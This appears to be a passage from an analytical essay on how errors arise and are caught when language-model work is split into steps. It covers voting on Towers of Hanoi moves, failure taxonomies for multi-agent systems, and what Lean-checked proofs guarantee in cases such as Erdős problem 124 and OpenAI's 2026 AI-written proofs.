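In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) chose the Towers of Hanoi, a task in which almost the only possible errors were wrong individual answers. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

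The researchers split the task into single moves. Each call to the model, GPT-4.1 mini, covered one move, and the prompt contained the position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one. If the smallest disk hadn't just moved, the model had to move it one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move with another disk. Every question therefore had exactly one correct answer, and the model didn't have to generate the next question. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately separated carrying out a plan from devising one, and tested only whether the model could carry it out.

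The model still made mistakes, at a rate of very roughly one in 1,000 moves. At that rate, a run of a million correct moves is practically impossible. The system therefore asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. If *p* is the chance that a single vote is correct, *k* is the required lead and *s* is the number of steps, the chance of getting every step right is at least

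(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)<sup>−*s*</sup>,

provided that the votes are independent and *p* is more than one half. With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, this is about 99.9 percent. The system also threw away answers that were very long or had the wrong format, because these were more often wrong and made it likelier that two votes on the same move would both be wrong. It then solved the whole puzzle without an error.

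One move took 18 votes. The prompt showed by example that each peg's disks were listed from bottom to top. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for this move, the model read this notation in two ways within one answer. It read one peg's list correctly but took the first disk on another peg's list, disk 14, for the top one. It then moved disk 13 onto disk 14, although disk 2 was on top of that peg.

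In a preliminary experiment, the model also proposed the splits, and votes decided which to use. It multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without error and got 95 percent of six-digit multiplications right. This is better evidence that models can build their own trees, although an arithmetic problem is much harder to split badly than a film review.

### When a wrong result passes the check

Voting compares several answers. Many systems instead check one answer at a time, keep the first that passes and build on it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, published in October, calculated what such a check has to achieve. Suppose a chain has *N* steps, the system tries each at most *R* times, the check rejects an answer with probability at most ρ, and an accepted answer is wrong with probability at most α. If earlier results are correct,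 the chance that the whole chain is correct is at least

[(1 − ρ<sup>*R*</sup>)(1 − α)]<sup>*N*</sup>.

More attempts increase the first factor, because the system is less likely to run out of tries, but they don't change the second. If one in 100 accepted answers is wrong, that rate stays the same however often the system tries again, unless somebody improves the answers or the check. A chain of 100 steps is guaranteed to be correct 95 percent of the time only if α is below about one in 1,950. An actual system might succeed with a higher α, because a later step might repair an earlier mistake.

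Like Meyerson and colleagues, Liu and colleagues take the decomposition as given. Their experiments don't test the guarantee either, as they acknowledge. In one, models attempted pairs of mathematics problems in which the second didn't depend on the first. Four DeepSeek models solved the second problem 36.2 percent of the time when they saw nothing from the first, 57.2 percent when they saw its answer, and 58.3 percent when they also saw the reasoning. Because the second problem didn't require the first answer, the improvement may come from other differences between the prompts, and the experiment can't show what happens when a step relies on a wrong result.

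Another experiment shows that retrying has limits at a leaf. On three-digit addition in base 7, a small model got 8 percent of the sums right on the first attempt, and 98 percent right at least once in 32 attempts. On multiplication in base 7 with seven or more digits, it never succeeded in 32 attempts. An evaluator would have to split such a question further, because neither retrying nor voting can select an answer that the model never gives.

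### Failures in teams of agents

When AI agents hand work to one another, they can fail in dividing the work or in carrying it out. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (October 2026) classifies these failures separately. It reports 804 failures in 650 runs by coding agents. Problems in dividing and assigning the work made up 28.5 percent, problems in managing its execution made up 29.0 percent, and two other categories covered the rest.

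Problems with dividing the work were about as common as problems with executing it, but the first category also includes divisions that only waste time, such as giving one agent too much to do. Required work had no agent responsible for it in only 16 instances. The most common execution problem was a subagent stopping too early, with 128 instances.

An older, widely used scheme by Cemri and colleagues attributes more of the failures to the instructions. According to *Agent Mesh* (2026), it is based on more than 200 tasks and sorts failures into specification issues, misalignment between agents, and faulty verification. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) puts these groups at 44.2, 32.3 and 23.5 percent of failures, and calls the first "system design".

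That first group also contains failures that look more like bad execution. Agents that ignored explicit instructions account for 11.8 percent of all failures, and agents that didn't recognize when they were finished account for 12.4 percent. Without these, the group's share falls from 44.2 to 20.0 percent, and it goes from the largest group to the smallest. *AgentRx* (2026) instead separates planning from execution by whether the plan was correct. Departing from a correct plan counts as an execution failure, while understanding the user but making the wrong plan counts as a planning failure. Requests that leave out necessary information have their own category.

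Failures in planning may still come first in time. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) found that in two hand-designed systems, failures clustered in the early steps and were closely tied to how the main agent planned and assigned the work. In a system that assembled a new team for each task, failures were spread out. A bad division of the work may cause no visible error until much later, which makes it harder to trace than, say, a web page that contradicts the answer.

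Most of these systems pass results up without showing how an agent got them. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of agents that search the web, the main agent saw only the final response of the agent it had sent. When a website blocked access to a page, agents working alone still answered about 73 percent of the affected questions correctly. With delegation, the figure was 52 or 54 percent, depending on whether delegating was optional. A main agent can't look for another source if it isn't told that the first one failed. But the affected questions may have differed between setups, so the gap may have other causes too.

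Endless trees are also a practical concern. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a survey in which some practitioners reported tasks that depended on each other in a circle.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,211 debates between models that ended with a wrong answer. In 94.9 percent of them, the agents failed to correct an earlier mistake. That is nearly true by definition, since a group that corrects its mistakes usually ends with the right answer.

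The comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative, because the model that labeled the errors didn't know how the debates had ended. Mistakes in reasoning occurred in 35 percent of the successful debates and the same share of the failed ones. Debaters stuck to a wrong understanding of the problem in 8 percent of the successful debates and 60 percent of the failed ones. This suggests that a local error often does little harm if someone still has the chance to notice it. The induction doesn't rely on errors being caught later, and a judge who sees only one step rarely gets a second chance to catch them.

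Pitre and colleagues also found that access to documents mattered much more than how the team was organized. Letting the agents search for evidence, which improves the leaves in the induction, lowered the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 percent on two sets of questions that require several facts. Adding judges by going from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

### Comparing the rankings

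The trials don't agree on a weakest assumption:

| Trial | Who divided the problem | What failed first or most often |
|---|---|---|
| Ought | Human experts | Steps with missing evidence, and unclear root claims |
| Barnes and colleagues | Two debaters, one dishonest | Evasion, then ambiguity, then arguments too large to check |
| Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues | The model | Leaves on medium lists, merging on long ones |
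| Meyerson and colleagues | The researchers | Single moves, which voting corrected |
| *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* | A main agent | Subagents that stopped early |

Much of the disagreement between trials comes from differences in what could go wrong in each. The rules of the Towers of Hanoi fix what every question means and what follows from each answer, so only single moves could be wrong. A list of words is hard to split badly. The film reviews and physics puzzles were in ordinary language, and much of the trouble there came from unclear claims and gaps between them. An evaluator who wants to know where a new tree is likely to fail should therefore check what nobody has fixed in advance before looking at anyone's error counts.

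Llama 3 70B and GPT-4.1 mini are older and far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which probably make fewer mistakes on single leaves and simple merges. It is less clear that a stronger model would have prevented the failure in the tree about the banned film, since the judges there had to notice that something was missing.

### One failure under two headings

The counts are also less reliable than they look, because one failure can often be classified under two assumptions. In the tree about the banned film, the obvious diagnosis is an invalid step, since the subclaims don't entail the root claim. But one could also say that "the film" changes meaning, because the last subclaim says that the reviewer is excited about the film spreading, while the root claim treats "the film" as "the film's political statement". Or one could say that the tree lacks a child about why the reviewer was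 glad. All three descriptions are correct, and the same repair would address all three.

Similarly, in the move that took 18 votes, the model answered a leaf incorrectly because it misread the order of a list. The subproblem "Reverse the following list:" is both a badly posed question and the result of a faulty split. Pitre and colleagues say that the same behavior can fall into different categories of their scheme depending on its role. For example, when a group drifts away from a correct answer, this can count as a failure to reach a stable agreement or to preserve a correction.

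Ought's list of causes shows how much this can affect a ranking. It names the trees behind each cause, and eight of the nine false acceptances have more than one. Suppose we count each tree only once, under the first cause that applies. The result depends on which cause we check first:

| Cause | All causes counted | Missing evidence checked first | Complexity checked first | Unclear claims, then ambiguous evidence checked first |
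|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence overlooked | 8 | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| Step too complex | 8 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Ambiguous or figurative evidence | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Root claim not clearly false | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In the last column, missing evidence comes before complexity. Complex steps tie for first place in the original count but don't appear in this one, although both counts use the same trees.

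Counting every cause, as Ought did, avoids an arbitrary choice but doesn't show which repair would have been enough. *AgentRx* instead assigns one category to the critical failure in each run, using a checklist of yes-or-no questions to settle doubtful cases. For a decomposition tree, a natural order would be to ask whether the question has exactly one correct answer, then whether everyone read it the same way, then whether the leaves are correct, and finally whether the step follows. The later questions depend on the earlier ones, because nobody can say whether a sentence is true, or what it entails, before settling what it means. Researchers who use this order will tend to blame wording more often than those who start with the steps, so two rankings are comparable only if the researchers asked the questions in the same order.

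## What machine-checked proofs guarantee and what they leave to people

A proof that a computer can check comes closer to meeting the induction's assumptions than any tree written in ordinary language. The author writes the theorem and its proof in an artificial language with exact rules. Lean is both such a language and the program that checks proofs written in it. Mathematicians and AI companies used it for many of the best-known AI proofs of 2026.

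People and AI systems usually build a Lean proof with commands called tactics. As Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *FaithSieve*, Lean keeps a list of goals, each with its own assumptions, and a tactic either settles a goal or replaces it with new ones. For example, if the goal is to prove that every natural number is even or odd, the induction tactic replaces it with two goals. One is to prove that 0 is even or odd, and the other is to prove that if *k* is even or odd, so is *k* + 1. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

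The goals form a decomposition tree, and Lean's rules ensure that most of the induction's assumptions hold. A term keeps the same definition wherever it occurs, which rules out equivocation between lemmas. A theorem can rely only on statements that Lean has already accepted, so there are no loops, and a proof by infinite descent must be written as an induction. Every expression has a value. Where ordinary mathematics leaves an expression undefined, Lean's main library, mathlib, assigns it a value by convention, so 1/0 is 0. A question about 1/0 therefore has exactly one correct answer, though perhaps not the one a reader expects.

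The kernel, a small program at the center of Lean, checks every inference in the finished proof. Even if the tactics contain bugs or the AI model that chose them is wrong, a faulty inference must still pass the kernel's check. The kernel also checks the whole tree. A Lean version of Barnes and Christiano's argument with one false leaf among 1,024 could not be completed, because it would need a proof of every leaf and the false leaf has no proof.

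Machine-checked proofs can be enormous. According to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Anthropic's formal proof of that theorem has 13 million lines. If people checked it and wrongly approved one line in every million, they would miss about 13 errors.

### Lemmas that are still open

People rarely write large proofs from start to finish. They first state the lemmas they expect to need, and in Lean they put the word "sorry" where each proof should be. Lean then accepts the lemmas provisionally, so people can check whether the lemmas would yield the theorem before spending months proving them.

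A proof that there are 8 primes up to 20 could start with two such lemmas, one stating that there are 4 primes up to 10 and the other that there are 4 from 11 to 20. Lean can confirm that these add up to 8 before either lemma is proved. It would also confirm a total of 9 if the second lemma had 5 instead of 4, because it has checked only the root's step, but nobody could then replace that lemma's "sorry" with a proof. Once no "sorry" is left, every path down the tree ends at an axiom or a definition, and the induction runs from there up to the theorem.

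Lean accepts the placeholder "sorry" in place of a proof, even for a false lemma. One forgotten "sorry" removes the guarantee, because a false lemma can be used to prove anything. The command "#print axioms" lists every axiom that a theorem depends on and shows whether its proof relies on a "sorry", even one many levels down.

*StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) offers something similar to people who write proofs in ordinary language. It translates and checks one sentence at a time. If a sentence fails, the user can set it aside and continue as if it were true. This is useful because a failed check is weak evidence of a mistake. With a small model from 2024 and up to ten tries per step, the system verified every step in only 27.9 percent of correct solutions to school problems.

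### Axioms and the checker itself

Ordinary Lean proofs rely on at most three standard axioms, which most mathematicians accept. Any other axiom is a leaf that nobody has proved.

Trail of Bits, a security company, showed in September 2026 that one extra axiom can let Lean prove a contradiction. Its researchers found a Lean function that extracts a piece of a string. For a piece at an extremely high position, the function's logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole text. A tactic called native_decide runs compiled code and adds an axiom that the result is right. The researchers could therefore prove both that the piece was empty and that it wasn't. Anything follows from a contradiction, so they derived Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean accepted the proof as correct.

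The kernel checked the proof correctly, since the theorem does follow from the false axiom. Anyone who ran "#print axioms" would have seen a fourth axiom listed. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

An error in the kernel would be worse because it would not appear on any list. Running the same kernel again would repeat the error, so the best protection is a second kernel written independently by other people. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release whose proofs anyone can recheck with an independent kernel. The release also lists its twelve main theorems and the axioms each one depends on, so readers can learn what it proves from twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

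### Proving the wrong statement

Somebody still has to read those statements and the definitions they use. If an author defines "prime" so that 1 counts, Lean will accept a valid proof that there are 9 primes up to 20. The word has the same meaning in every lemma, so checking individual steps would not reveal the problem.

Wang and colleagues' system, FaithSieve, looks for the first mistake in an ordinary-language proof by translating doubtful steps into Lean. It sorts translation errors into eight kinds. Here they are for the claim "Every prime greater than 2 is odd":

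| Error | Faulty translation | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing assumption | Every prime is odd | No |
| Too general | Every whole number greater than 2 is odd | No |
| Not general enough | Every prime from 3 to 100 is odd | Yes |
| Wrong objects | Every square number greater than 2 is odd | No |
| Wrong quantifier | Some prime greater than 2 is odd | Yes |
| Wrong direction | Every odd number is a prime greater than 2 | No |
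| Assumption and conclusion swapped | Every odd prime is greater than 2 | Yes |
| Vacuous or trivial | Every odd prime greater than 2 is odd | Yes |

A wrong translation into Lean is more dangerous when the translated statement is true, because Lean will accept a proof of it. A false statement may waste time, but Lean can't prove it, so somebody is likely to recheck the translation.

Two experts compared 135 of the system's formal statements with the claims they were supposed to express, and found that 20 didn't match. FaithSieve uses a language model to screen for such mismatches, but it caught 7 of the 20. It accepted the other 13 along with 105 faithful statements, so about one in nine accepted statements was unfaithful. Of these 13, six were vacuous or trivial, five had extra or stronger assumptions, and five had weaker conclusions, with some overlap. All of these flaws make a statement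 easier to prove.

The screening was still worthwhile. On 350 olympiad-style problems, FaithSieve with GPT-5.4 correctly identified the first wrong step, or that there was none, 81 percent of the time. Looser screening let through more formal proofs of the wrong statements, and the figure fell to 71 percent, slightly below the 72 percent that GPT-5.4 achieved by just reading the proofs.

### Erdős problem 124

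A statement can also be wrong before anybody translates it. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle solved a problem posed by Paul Erdős and proved the answer in Lean. Nguyễn (2025) asked whether this was a big deal in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean users' forum. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew Erdős's problems should first confirm that the statement was the right one.

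The problem starts from a few whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7, and lists the powers of each:

- 1, 3, 9, 27, …
- 1, 4, 16, 64, …
- 1, 7, 49, 343, …

The problem is to determine whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum of entries from these lists, using each entry at most once. The fractions 1/(*d* − 1), one for each starting number *d*, are assumed to add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the fractions are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

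In this form, the problem follows from a known result called Brown's criterion. If the entries in ascending order start with 1, and each later entry is at most 1 more than the sum of those before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries. For any entry *x* greater than 1, the powers of *d* below *x* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1), so all the smaller entries add up to at least *x* − 1, as the criterion requires. For example, the entries below 49 add up to 69.

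Erdős and three colleagues posed a harder question in a 1996 paper, in which the 1s are not available and the starting numbers have no common factor. Without the three 1s, the argument guarantees only that the smaller entries add up to *x* − 4, so the criterion no longer applies. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, wrote in the thread that Aristotle's proof did not seem to cover this version.

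Erdős had asked the easier question in two problem collections in 1997, and Bloom speculated that he might have written it down wrongly. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as also saying that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis. Harmonic's Boris Alexeev believed that the Lean statement matched the question on Bloom's website or was slightly stronger, so comparing the two would not have revealed the problem. Someone had to know the 1996 paper to notice the difference.

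In Lean's public benchmark for AI systems, new problems go through a careful review before they are added, and a program checks the solutions.

### Correct steps that don't finish the proof

*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs in a university linear algebra course. The system divides a proof into small claims, states each as a Lean lemma with "sorry" in place of its proof, and tries to prove the lemmas one at a time. If it proves them all, it tries to derive the theorem from them.

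Students wrote 137 proofs during the study. Experts judged 56 of them correct. Another 57 contained at least one wrong step, and 24 had only correct steps but were incomplete. A judge who checked each step but not whether the steps established the theorem would have passed 80 proofs, 30 percent of them incomplete.

Suppose a student has to prove that a whole number is even if and only if its square is even, but shows only that even numbers have even squares. Everything the student wrote is correct, but no child covers the other half of the root, that a number with an even square must be even. The step from child to root isn't locally sound, because the same kind of step would take us from the true statement "Multiples of 4 have squares that are multiples of 4" to the false statement "A whole number is a multiple of 4 if and only if its square is." The second statement fails for 2, which is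 not a multiple of 4 although its square is. The student's theorem is true, but the proof doesn't show it, and in Lean the missing half would remain as an open goal.

LeanSide also mistranslated some claims, far more often when the student had made a mistake. The experts found unfaithful translations for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 wrong ones. One common reason was that the system kept revising a translation until Lean could read it. If a student forgot to transpose a matrix and so multiplied matrices of incompatible sizes, Lean couldn't interpret the product, and the system silently corrected the mistake.

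To help students see when a formal statement changes their meaning, LeanSide translates it back into ordinary language and shows it beside their own text. Although none of the students knew enough Lean to write a proof in it, they agreed with the experts on 87 percent of the faithful translations and 83 percent of the unfaithful ones. This suggests that people can often check a translation of their own words without knowing the formal language.

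### Strict checking without a formal language

Lean's library doesn't yet define every concept that current research uses, so many new proofs exist only in ordinary language. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tried to make an AI agent check such proofs almost as strictly as a proof checker would. For each step, the agent had to write out the missing details, list what the step relied on from the rest of the proof and from other work, and give a proof or an exact source for every outside result. The agent accepted a proof only if every step passed.

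Sun used 21 research-level proofs that experts had already judged, 11 valid and 10 invalid. The results are averages over three runs:

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof at once | 7.3 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 |
| Strict step-by-step agent | 8 | 10 |

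The strict agent rejected every invalid proof, but it judged only 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, no better than plain sentence-by-sentence reading. There were only ten invalid proofs, so a method that misses as many as one in four could also reject them all by chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 correctly when told to look for flaws and gaps, though Sun suspects that it had learned from published discussions of these problems.

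The three valid proofs that the agent didn't accept all relied on unstated conventions. One assumed, as specialists in that field normally do, that a certain group was linear, meaning that matrices can represent it. The other two assumed that a matrix had no zeros on its diagonal, although the stated condition allowed them. Each proof was missing a child step that experts supply without thinking. The agent accepted the first proof when Sun gave it the reference solution and the problem's original conditions.

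### What experts checked in late 2026

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture said that one can get from any corner of a polyhedron to any other by following a number of edges that is at most a polynomial in the number of dimensions and the number of facets, or flat sides. Huiberts, an expert on linear programming, wrote in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that she had not looked at the proof but believed the result because it had a Lean certificate. Testing an example directly would be hopeless, since the smallest polyhedron in the proof has 10<sup>10<sup>19</sup></sup> dimensions.

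Huiberts instead explained what the theorem means for the simplex method, a standard way of solving optimization problems. The textbook version moves along edges from corner to corner, so it can't always finish in polynomial time. Versions that slightly shift the constraints avoid this limit. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports that experts were discussing the results by email and that one was planning an online seminar. The theorem's statement needed little checking because it is short and uses standard terms.

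OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, released in early December, shows that some space matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the formal proof checked in Lean uses only the standard axioms and leaves no step unproved. But it covers only the existence of one such space, not the further claim in the six accompanying papers that there are infinitely many.

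The formal proof also uses a different argument from the main paper, so it confirms the paper's central conclusion without checking the paper's reasoning. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that if an argument goes from *a* to *b* and then to *c*, a direct formal proof that *a* implies *c* doesn't show that either step was right. For OpenAI's other AI-written papers, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) marks which results have formal proofs and quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the rest "could have issues".

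OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions required the most work from experts. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. A committee of five outside experts reviewed the proof. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that they were checking whether the formal definitions matched those standard in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal proof matched the ordinary-language version.

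By November 25, Douglas and colleagues had found that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructs is Yang–Mills theory. Proving that something with certain properties exists is not enough if other things could have those properties too. For example, proving that there is an odd number between 24 and 28 doesn't show that there is a prime between them, and there isn't one. Douglas and colleagues wrote stronger tests, which OpenAI's construction passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction builds on, a fault that proof checkers don't detect.
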